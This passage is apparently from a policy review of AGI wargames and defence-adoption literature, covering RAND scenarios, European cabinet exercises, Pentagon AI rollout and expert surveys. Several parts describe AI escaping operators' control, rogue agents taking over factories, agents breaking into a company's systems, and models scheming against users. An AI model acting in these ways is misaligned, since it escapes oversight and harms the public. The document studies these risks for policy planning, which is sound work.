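| The safety risks deserve more weight | Give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it |

Players' definitions of AGI also affected their advice by changing how much time they thought they had. Suppose two players believe the company's test results. One thinks AGI means a system that can do a skilled person's intellectual work, and concludes that the country has gained a huge workforce it must now learn to use. The other thinks AGI means a system that will soon improve itself far beyond human ability, and concludes that the next few weeks may matter more than the next few years. They could argue about policy for the whole two hours without noticing that they define AGI differently.

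The players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a "durable first-mover advantage". Durability matters because a state that is first by three months may gain very little, and risking a war over that would be reckless. Players' views on what the advantage would consist of affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China.

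Belief in a first-mover advantage could plausibly have led players to recommend confronting China, but the exercise can't show that it did. Someone who already favours confrontation may find such an advantage easier to believe in, or may cite it to justify a policy chosen for other reasons. The players also heard each other's arguments, so the 60 to 96 seats across six sessions can't be treated as independent observations.

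A randomised version would be much more informative. RAND could tell half the groups that experts expect the loser to catch up within six months, and tell the other half that experts expect it never to catch up. If the two halves gave different advice, good intelligence on how soon the loser could catch up, if ever, would be very valuable. If they gave the same advice, the assessment that players asked for might not change their recommendations. The second result is quite possible. Researchers randomised the briefings in the Stanford crisis game, and the stated accuracy of an AI weapon had no measurable effect on players' choices.

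RAND has since built a game called Breakwater to study this subject more directly. RAND uses it to explore when competitors in an AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, and how their beliefs about the timetable affect the risks they take (RAND, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

#### What players thought was holding AI companies back

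Players debated what was limiting AI companies' progress. They often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, both of which would mainly provide more compute. They also suggested letting laboratories use proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

More money and electricity would help in a long race, but much less in this scenario. A power station or large data centre that the government approved after the first briefing would probably not be running by China's target date. Opening up secret government data could be much quicker, but it would give spies more places to steal the data from, and the data may not help a company reach AGI. It might be more useful for training existing models to do military work, since participants at Livermore had complained that targeting data was scarce. The proposal might therefore speed up adoption more than it would help in the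 race the players were worried about.

### Cyber Surprise: China's networks become secure

In the Cyber Surprise scenario, China already has a working system, not just the ambition to build one, as in Two Moonshots. RAND ran Cyber Surprise six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. A newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes the scenario and the players' reactions.

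US intelligence learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse code, write it and repair its weaknesses. As the system comes into use, American agencies start to lose access they have had for years to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption just before a major typhoon that threatens its chip production and communications. The evidence points to Beijing but doesn't prove it was responsible. The Chinese state may have ordered the attacks, its AI may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be taking advantage of the confusion.

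At the start, China has only made its own computers more secure. That is still a serious loss for the United States, because its spies and military hackers depend on flaws that China hasn't found. If China fixes flaws faster than American agencies can find new ones, the agencies lose a source of intelligence and a way to attack. Strategists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another less safe.

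#### "Use it or lose it"

Many players wanted to respond aggressively, by sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting the remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it" and feared a lasting change in the balance of power more than a temporary setback.

An example with invented numbers shows why waiting seemed so damaging. Suppose American agencies have 100 ways into Chinese networks, and LING MAO closes a fifth of those that remain each day. After a week, 21 are left, so a president who spent that week finding out who was behind the attacks would lose almost four-fifths of the options. Any steady loss of access creates the same pressure to act before the facts are clear.

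Despite the pressure, the options aren't good. Using secret access for an attack usually reveals that access, so the United States might lose its best way of finding out what LING MAO could do. Sabotaging the system might slow further repairs, but it would not reopen flaws China had already fixed, and China might have another copy. Stealing the model would also leave Chinese networks secure, but it would let the United States repair its own networks in the same way. That seems more useful than revenge if the main danger is further attacks.

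Sabotage is even riskier when the United States doesn't know who was responsible. If Beijing had lost control of its AI, an American attack might disrupt its efforts to regain control. If a third party was responsible, the United States would be attacking the wrong country.

The players also lacked reliable information about how far comparable American models had progressed. This is perhaps the most surprising gap, because it might have been easier to get information from a few companies in California than from inside a Chinese security programme. If an American company were two months from an equally capable system, the United States could soon repair its own networks just as quickly, and it would have much less reason to risk sabotage.

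#### What the script decides

Cyber Surprise depicts an advantage that is close to software-only. In its script, China has a large lead and quickly turns it into a useful tool, which are two of the premises of a decisive advantage. Players are left to judge how long the advantage would last and how to respond. Their fear of a permanent shift is therefore evidence of how people react to such a lead, but not of whether it would be permanent.

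The scenario also leaves out the difficulty of installing software repairs. An AI can find a flaw and write a repair in minutes, but many organisations leave known flaws open for months because they worry that an update will break something. A whole country would struggle to repair its networks as quickly as China does in the scenario. If the repairs took a year, the United States would have more time to investigate and less reason to rush.

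Escalating is easy in this format because RAND writes the crisis before anyone plays, and no team plays China. A player can recommend sabotage in the first turn without a Chinese player deciding how to retaliate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave players an opponent in a game on 21 July. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two committees of the House of Representatives played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The agent can respond to players' moves, so they face some consequences, but nobody knows how closely it resembles China's leadership.

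The players' willingness to escalate is still worth taking seriously, because losing blocs in Intelligence Rising also attacked the leading bloc, even though other players could retaliate.

### Robot Insurgency: the same attack with three possible culprits

Robot Insurgency starts with a cyberattack that nobody can attribute. It has disrupted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. People first played the game in spring 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

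In the first turn, the players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to be ready to preempt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues point out that a government can hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation in the same week.

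The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The same "no-regrets" idea came up at the Washington meeting.

Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know where the machines were, which were most at risk and which companies, including those abroad, could switch them off. The players had no list with this information, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors instead. Some proposed physical off switches, because software switches might not work on a machine that had already been hacked. Players in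 two sessions worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. That range suggests they had little idea what would work. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

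Even when facing rogue agents, at least some players in every session argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and asked for a plan to continue AI research during a cyberattack. Continuing the research could easily conflict with shutting down suspect data centres, since a laboratory needs data centres to do it.

After learning that AI agents were behind the attack in Robot Insurgency, players in every session said that cooperation with China would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing ready beforehand. In Two Moonshots, support for cooperation came from the players most worried about safety. The results probably differ because Robot Insurgency's second turn establishes that the danger is real, threatens both countries and is neither government's fault, while Two Moonshots gives players a risk that they can discount. The Robot Insurgency players' support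 for cooperation after a disaster is therefore weak evidence of whether they would support it early enough to prevent one.

### Pandemics, public unrest and the economy

Viral Uplift starts when a virus created with the help of AI accidentally escapes and causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues report on ten sessions, each with about 12 people, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts.

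These players disagreed about whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats or a game changer. If AI mostly helps people who already have dangerous skills, a government can concentrate on those people, but restricting the models becomes more important if AI gives such skills to many others. The players also had to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would be just as useful in a natural pandemic.

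In the Societal Warfare scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their fears about AI safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions with former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. They concluded that the Chinese messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the games can't test it because the campaign was scripted.

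RAND also ran scenarios about an economic crisis and about business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., 2026) covers 26 of these games, played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers, and the researchers conclude that existing safety nets might be inadequate.

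Adding these 26 games to the 26 in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* may count some sessions twice, because both collections include the business and civil society scenario over some of the same months. The second collection also includes Cyber Surprise, so RAND treats that scenario as evidence about both loss of control and a Chinese lead.

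The most practical advice for businesses comes from *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which combines observations from five RAND exercises with interviews and earlier research. It recommends that frontier developers have separate risk teams, formal ways for staff to raise an alarm, and written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A smaller company that only uses AI could start by putting one executive in charge, listing its AI systems and making sure people can override important decisions. Large customers, investors and insurers could reward developers that manage risk well. These are the researchers' proposals, so they don't show how many of the exercise players would support them.

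Such measures could help in a crisis, because a government that calls a company at night will make more progress if someone there has the authority to answer. But they depend on companies choosing to act, and a developer that believes it is in a race may be less willing to.

### Three European cabinets and a national AI champion

In the American games, the companies with useful knowledge were mostly separate from the government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a more awkward problem. The 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet ministers whose government had publicly backed and funded the company that caused the trouble. RAND Europe ran the programme with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body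 that tests advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

The company's model, FlowGPT, is one of the most capable in the world, and criminals are using it for cyberattacks on a large scale. The ministers have some power over the company, but using that power against a national champion would be expensive and would mean admitting they had failed to supervise it. They also depend on the company's account of the risks, which might be biased.

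In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so people can download it and run it on their own computers. The government can no longer solve the problem by persuading one company to restrict access. It has to protect the likely targets instead, but the officials found that their national agencies had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

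Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, officials spent much of the discussion debating whether the attacks amounted to one instead of responding to them. They also found that specific advice for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. They struggled to decide whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. Everyone saw the need for international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

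The European exercises suggest that the American government in Two Moonshots could have demanded information as a condition of its support. Public funding and contracts give a government leverage, and a company is likely to agree to more before it gets the money than afterwards. But funding also gives ministers a reason to protect the company, so a government that paid for the leading AI project could know more about its dangers and still find it harder to act on them.

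These three exercises are separate from the 17 games in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*. Those games were held between October 2025 and February 2026, either in Europe or with European scenarios.

### Did players keep asking for the same things?

If people facing very different crises ask for the same capability, a government can develop it without knowing which crisis will come. The main candidates are independent technical assessment, lines of communication with AI companies, and plans made in advance.

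| Exercise | Technical assessment | Channels to AI companies | Plans made in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Check the Chinese timetable and the company's claim | A framework for working with developers | Ways to act faster than normal procedures allow |
| Cyber Surprise | Reliable knowledge of Chinese and American models | Implied by players' ignorance of American models | Plans for infrastructure, the economy and allies |
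| Robot Insurgency | Rapid analysis of an unfamiliar AI model | Partnerships with laboratories and makers of robots | A detailed response plan |
| Viral Uplift | Monitoring of proliferation, alongside disease surveillance | Not a headline request | Playbooks for the main issues |
| Societal Warfare | A clearer view of frontier AI development | Partnerships formed before a crisis | Playbooks for managing risk and responding to incidents |
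| European exercises | Independent evaluation of AI risks | A regular flow of information from developers | Agreed crisis thresholds and communications strategies |

Plans appear in every row, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND's method made requests for plans very likely in any session. The researchers set out to learn which "playbooks" players wanted, and their notetakers looked for them. The notetakers also recorded needs that a discussion only implied, as well as those that players stated. The details are more informative, such as the European officials' trouble deciding when a problem becomes a national crisis.

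The request for technical assessment is more convincing because the method left room for other answers. Notetakers were looking for useful capabilities of any kind, and players in Viral Uplift gave top priority to disease surveillance. Assessment came up most clearly when players had to decide what an AI system could do or whether to believe its maker. Officials from four countries asked for it, possibly at sessions RAND's hosts held in Washington, Berlin, The Hague and Paris.

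Independence is harder to achieve than the players' requests suggest. In Robot Insurgency, many players noted that most AI experts work in the private sector and thought the government might need laboratories' help to understand a dangerous model. The Europeans worried about relying on the developer for this help. A government could ask one company to check another's model, but competitors have their own biases and may be unwilling to share secrets. A public team would take years to build, so the work would have to start well before a crisis. The UK AI Security Institute already does this kind of work, which gives it useful experience but also an interest in the conclusion that other governments need the same capability.

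Channels to AI companies are useful in fewer situations, and help most when a cooperative company controls the dangerous model. Officials can't use them to shut down an open-weight model or a Chinese one, although American companies could still provide expertise and help with defence.

Players also often asked for a fast way to find out who was responsible. In Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, they struggled to choose a response because they couldn't identify the attacker. But RAND wrote these scenarios to leave the attacker's identity uncertain, which partly explains why the request kept coming up.

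The European exercises had different partners and players from the American ones but used RAND's method, so they are only partly independent. The Washington meeting provides some separate support for making plans in advance.

Smith and colleagues at RAND suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly identify the attacker, or whose infrastructure already has better protection. This would be a better test than more sessions of the same kind. If players who reliably knew who the attacker was still couldn't agree on a response, attribution was not their main problem. RAND could also give players a finished playbook and ask them to criticise it.

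## January to August 2026: how AI capability turns into military power

In RAND's Cyber Surprise game, China's new AI system starts securing the country's networks almost as soon as it is deployed. Armed forces rarely get results from a new technology that quickly, but by August 2026 there was new evidence that some parts of adoption can happen very fast.

### From a model's release to a fighting unit

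Suppose a company releases a model that can plan an army brigade's resupply better than the brigade's own staff can. Seven things have to happen before the brigade fights any differently, although some can overlap.

Security officials first have to approve the software for a military network. The Pentagon has become much faster at this. Its GenAI.mil platform, which gives staff access to commercial AI models, opened 54 days after the order to launch it, according to Joshua Marcuse's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. Marcuse is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, one of the platform's suppliers, so he has an interest in its success.

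A resupply plan depends on secrets, such as where each unit is, so the model also has to run on classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies, and Oracle soon joined them. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the agreements cover networks that handle secret and more highly classified data, but some companies were still finalising the details. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Pentagon left Anthropic out because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. Other companies' models were to replace Anthropic's Claude on the classified networks. A contract dispute can therefore deprive a unit of a model that works well, however much AI improves.

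Next, the model needs the brigade's data on fuel, ammunition, vehicles and roads, which may be in separate systems not designed to work together. AI can write the software to connect them and clean up inconsistent records. But the data's owners have to grant access, and a model can't recover information that nobody collected.

Then someone has to test whether the model's plans work. CNAS (2026) warned in April that general-purpose AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways, are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, and have schemed against their users in demonstrations. AI can generate thousands of test cases, but the brigade will also want field trials with real trucks and an opponent who interferes. Frequent releases make testing harder. If a trial takes six months and a new model arrives every two, the brigade has to choose between a tested model that is three releases behind and a newer, untested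 one.

AI has already saved the most time in training. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, gives an example from Ukraine in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. An average pilot steering an attack drone by video hits the target 15 to 20 percent of the time, and an elite pilot up to 75 percent. When AI guides the drone over the last few hundred metres, a pilot with about 30 minutes of training hits the target more than 80 percent of the time. Factories also need to make fewer drones, since a force uses five per hit at a 20 percent hit rate and 1.25 at 80 percent. Joshi's figures come from his reporting among operators and manufacturers, not from a controlled trial.

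Doctrine and organisation are harder to change. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes the American military staff as a 200-year-old Napoleonic model that is too slow for war with AI agents, and recommends smaller command structures. An AI model could draft new doctrine in an afternoon, but commanders would still have to test it and agree to it, and some officers would lose their posts. *Agentic Warfare*, a separate paper from Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, describes military experiments with AI as fragmented and poorly connected to doctrine, training and funding.

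New forces and equipment come last. A better plan may show that the brigade needs more trucks, which Congress has to fund and a factory has to build. Recent reforms have made it easier for the Pentagon to buy software, but the other paper, Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, estimates that only about 100 of the Pentagon's thousands of AI and software programmes move as fast as the new rules allow. The supply of weapons is a tighter limit. CNAS reports that the war with Iran has greatly depleted American munitions stocks. AI might help the United States use its remaining missiles better, but factories still have to replace those already fired.

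| Step | What better AI could do | What else sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval | Find flaws and prepare the documents | How much risk officials will accept |
| Classified access | Little | Contracts, and computers on secure networks |
| Connection to data | Write connecting software and clean up records | Owners' permission, and data nobody has collected |
| Testing | Generate test cases and run simulations | Field trials |
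| Training | Make tools easier to use and tutor the users | Time away from other duties |
| Doctrine and organisation | Draft new methods and try them in simulations | Commanders' agreement, careers and sometimes law |
| Forces and equipment | Improve designs and plan production | Budgets, factories and materials |

#### What 1.7 million users show

Marcuse reports that GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million active users in roughly six months, more than 42 percent of the people who work in American defence. These users created 100,000 custom AI agents and processed over 11 million documents. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the policy behind this adoption. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had said that the department had deployed too little AI in the past and now needed to integrate it rapidly. Its 2026 AI strategy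 reflects that aim.

The figures are strong evidence that an armed force can give people access to AI quickly, but much weaker evidence of military change. Eleven million documents among 1.7 million users is only six or seven each in half a year. That average may hide some very heavy users, and people can use a chatbot without giving it a document, but the figures don't show that any combat unit now fights differently. When the Pentagon announced the classified agreements, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how the department would use the new tools.

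Growing military use of AI also creates a compute bottleneck. Marcuse writes that defence demand for AI output vastly exceeds even optimistic forecasts of the government's supply. He wants the Pentagon to stop relying on separate government data centres and find secure ways to use ordinary commercial ones, which Google sells. He argues that commercial infrastructure would also be harder to destroy than a few easily targeted government sites. That is plausible for a missile attack but less obvious for a cyberattack, since the older government centres have the kind of air gap that Weisiger considers a state's main defence.

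### Two theories of why adoption is slow

The case for slow adoption draws on one theory about armed forces and another about whole economies.

Michael Horowitz set out the first in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a lot of reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but the American and Japanese navies did more to turn them into a main striking force. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required less reorganisation. Suicide bombing was cheap, but established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it because it did not fit the way they were organised.

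In Horowitz's theory, an innovation that is hard to adopt gives a longer advantage to whoever masters it first, because rivals face the same difficulties. A lead can therefore matter even when adoption is slow. The theory suggests that the valuable lead is in using AI, and that the country with the best laboratory may not be the one that gets it. Access to a commercial model is now cheap, but reorganising a staff or a fleet is still hard. If the theory is right, many armed forces should soon have capable AI, but far fewer should fight differently because of it.

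Horowitz applied the argument to AGI in his interview with ChinaTalk. He objected to the assumptions that AGI will arrive as a single jump in capability and that a technical breakthrough is the same as government adoption. He fears that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the government lags, held back by bureaucracy, old budgeting systems and the administration's relationship with Congress. China might reach the same capability later but adopt it faster. He also thinks it is unclear whether military benefits grow in proportion to AI's abilities.

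The second theory comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that countries gain more power from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, than from dominating the newest industries, which many accounts treat as the way countries rise. These gains arrive over decades, as many industries learn to use the technology. In the late nineteenth century, Germany was ahead in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through much more of its economy. Ding gives much of the credit to institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. In an article with Allan Dafoe, he extends the argument to armed forces, where electricity also had broad, delayed effects that depended on civilian industry.

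If Ding is right, China's policy of spreading AI through its economy may matter more than its position in model rankings. The commentary with the *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* gives the policy's adoption targets as 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Like GenAI.mil's user count, these targets do not measure how much AI changes the work, because an office that tries a chatbot once and a factory that redesigns its production line could both count as adopters.

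Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, and there is a more serious reason to doubt that AI will follow the same pattern.

### Could AGI do the work itself?

Unlike an electric generator in a factory, an AGI might redesign the organization that adopts it. By definition it could do nearly all the intellectual work of adoption, including writing software, finding security flaws, designing tests, teaching soldiers and comparing thousands of possible doctrines. Marcuse already sees a small version of this at the Pentagon, where staff are building agents without writing code, and these are displacing some start-ups' products. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade or less and to bring "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought and the future of war.

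An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this reply makes. Suppose the first five steps take 18 months, doctrine and reorganisation take 12, and new equipment takes 36, one after another, for a total of 66 months. An AGI that made the first five steps ten times faster would cut the total to about 50 months, and halving the time for doctrine and reorganisation would bring it to about 44. New equipment would still take 36 of those months. But for a unit that needs no new equipment and little new doctrine, the total would fall from 18 months to less than two.

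Some of the remaining delay could shrink in a crisis. A government that thinks it is about to lose a war can waive laws, budget limits and testing rules, but it would still need time to build a shipyard. Estimates based on peacetime procurement may therefore overstate the delay in a crisis, at least for the steps that only need approval.

An AGI also needs access to military systems to connect them, so officials have to trust it before it can do the work that would help them decide whether to trust it. They could let it work on copies of the systems first, but that takes time. They could also skip the checks, but that increases the risk of losing control of the AGI.

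Cyber operations avoid most of these delays because they need no factory and a small unit can use the software. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* holds that AGI would cause strategic surprise only if a state integrated it into its military capabilities. A state would need the least outside help to do that in a cyber unit.

Even here, Horowitz thinks people overestimate how easily an attacker can break into a well-defended network at a chosen moment, though he accepts that unknown software flaws and serious cyber capabilities exist. Stuxnet succeeded, but it was very hard to achieve. His argument is strongest against a cyberattack that has to work everywhere at once. It is weaker as a forecast, because much of Stuxnet's difficulty lay in the expert labour it required, which AGI would make abundant.

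### The Washington meeting: no single milestone

In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published its account of the September 2025 meeting at the US Capitol. The participants came from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society, and included two Democratic members of the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu.

Speakers "broadly agreed" that more capable and autonomous AI could pose serious risks, which people with very different forecasts could accept. The more useful finding is that the risks grow as AI gets better at reasoning, acts with more autonomy and contributes more to research, planning and decisions, rather than depending on a single technological milestone. Speakers expected these abilities to appear unevenly, and several warned that even partial progress in reasoning could have outsized effects.

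It would be hard to choose one milestone for AGI because the speakers described it differently. One pictured "millions of programmers". Another spoke of "deception machines" that would keep governments and armed forces permanently confused by false information. A third meant a system that could "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research. A government would look for the first in the labour market, the second in its intelligence reports and the third inside AI companies, and might see one of them years before the others.

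This supports Mazarr's doubt that one state would be ahead in everything. But the absence of a single milestone doesn't rule out a large lead, because a laboratory whose research accelerates smoothly can leave its rivals far behind.

Participants also thought competitiveness might depend less on who builds the most advanced model first than on who integrates AI effectively at scale, and that cheap, "good enough" systems could bring large economic and strategic benefits. Early adopters might build advantages in research, decisions and operations. These views are close to Ding's theory, although they came up mainly in a discussion of China's economy.

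Several speakers wanted AI in national security to meet the standards that apply to weapons, since the government would not field a weapon it knew to be unreliable. The panels did not conclude that armed forces should adopt AI as fast as possible. They distinguished escalation *over* AI, in which states take risks to gain or block a technological lead, from escalation *through* AI, in which AI used in cyber operations, information warfare or military decisions causes a miscalculation. Slow adoption limits escalation through AI but may do little about escalation over AI, which can begin before armed forces use the technology.

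### OpenAI's interviews with security leaders

In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues thanked 18 people by name for speaking with them. They include H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, Christine Fox, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Jon Finer and Anne Neuberger, both former deputy national security advisers. Five of the 18 held senior posts in the American nuclear weapons complex, three of them at Los Alamos. The list also includes Horowitz, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and OpenAI's own chief economist. All 18 work or have worked for American institutions, so the views gathered come from one country's establishment.

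Pruet and colleagues sort the effects of AI into three dimensions of statecraft, and examine one uncertainty in each.

The first dimension is deterrence and the ability to project force. Here they ask whether AI will sharply accelerate militarily important science. Their example is submarines that carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. If AI made undersea sensing research ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed, but the science of finding submarines would be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Finding submarines in practice would also require somebody to build sensors and spread them across an ocean. A scientific breakthrough would start the long process of adoption, but it might frighten a rival well before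 that process was complete.

The second is the resources that support national power. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They suggest two measures that governments could track. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between deciding to use computing power for a national purpose and having it available. The latency measure is the more original, because a country could own most of the world's chips and still need months to put them to military use.

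The third is a state's ability to understand its rivals and its surroundings. The uncertainty here is how long secrets will last. AI might infer what a cabinet discussed from patterns in public behaviour, or rediscover a technical secret without stealing anything. Academics did the same without AI when they reinvented public-key cryptography, which British intelligence had invented years earlier and kept secret. AI might also make rivals harder to read, since important discoveries could happen inside a data centre with little outward sign.

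Pruet and colleagues then consider how the shape of AI progress affects the temptation to attack. If benefits grow gradually with resources, the weaker state loses more by attacking than by waiting, but it has a stronger reason to strike first if a threshold brings sudden dominance. "Spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, falls between these cases, with cybersecurity as the main example. The spiky case fits the stages of adoption best, because AI improves quickly in cyber and armed forces can quickly use the improvement.

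OpenAI sells AI, which seems to have affected the paper's emphasis more than its honesty. Interviewees often stressed adoption, and one said the problem was "a visceral belief gap", meaning that leaders had the information but too little direct experience to act on it. Yet the uncertainties that Pruet and colleagues list are all technical, and they don't include how fast armed forces will adopt AI. Pruet and colleagues explain that they chose questions AI laboratories could help answer, which is reasonable, but a reader who looks only at the list will miss what the interviewees talked about most. OpenAI also needs vast data centres, so it benefits if governments come to see compute as a source of national power, whether or not they should.

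Pruet and colleagues also write that much of the argument over timing has narrowed to whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten, and that both are short compared with the time institutions take to change. The first claim is too strong, since Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. The second is better supported, because a submarine programme or a reform of the officer corps takes longer than ten years, so governments would have to begin before the forecasters agree.

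### *Superpowers and AGI*: from capability to power

*Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, focuses on the problem of turning AI capability into military power. It is by Jacob Stokes, a China specialist who worked on Joe Biden's vice-presidential staff, and presents one analyst's argument rather than the findings of an expert meeting. Stokes calls his method "informed speculation". Because he assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, his conclusions can't support a forecast of when it will arrive, but they are useful for checking claims about what would follow.

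Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The system would have to do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. In Ukraine, for example, a small program that recognises a vehicle already gets most drones to the target, so putting a far more intelligent system on board would cost more and perhaps add very few hits.

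He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power:

- **Economic growth and productive capacity.** A richer state can afford larger forces, but growth depends on firms putting AGI to use, which is the slow process Ding describes.
- **Influence over the global information environment.** A state whose AI systems people everywhere rely on could shape what they read and believe. Other countries can refuse those systems or build their own.
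- **New military capabilities.** These have to pass through the stages of adoption, quickly for a cyber tool and slowly for a fleet.
- **Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.** An AGI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend could harm the state that built it before it harms anyone else.
- **Downstream political effects.** Mass unemployment, for example, could divide a country and weaken its government just as its technology became stronger.

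The last two are the most interesting because they are ways a state could lose power by getting AGI first. Most arguments about a decisive advantage cover only the gains. Stokes's list doesn't include the size of each effect, so it can't show that the losses would cancel the gains. A state might also defeat its rival despite unrest at home.

Stokes divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, only one has it, and both have it. He admits the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually and without being visible, as speakers at the Washington meeting expected. The third phase might then pass without either government being sure it had begun.

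China may not be running the race that this sequence implies. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), citing his report, adds that China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths towards AGI, and that Chinese investment in robotics might open a different route to it. Participants in Washington also thought AGI played a more limited role in Chinese strategy. Both assessments rest largely on public evidence. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little sign of a Chinese AGI programme run from the top, but acknowledged that he could not see into the country's defence sector.

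Stokes considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme in many respects, because chips, data centres and skilled engineers all have ordinary civilian uses, which would make secret work hard to detect. He nonetheless wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI, open diplomatic channels on AI with China and US allies, and run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If the United States did steal a model, its armed forces would still have to approve, connect and test it like any other, and its original owner might have tampered with it.

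## April to September 2026: two surveys of security experts

In the spring of 2026, two American organisations surveyed much larger groups than OpenAI had interviewed. The Institute for Security and Technology asked national security practitioners when they expect AGI, whether people will keep control of AI, and how it will affect war. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank, asked foreign policy experts how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Neither organisation reported a result on whether the first state with AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but some of the answers are relevant to the premises behind that claim.

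### Who the 111 practitioners were

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations and collected 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most participants filled in an online form designed to take 30 to 50 minutes, while 16 answered in interviews. The institute offered $150 to everyone who finished. The Future of Life Institute funded the project.

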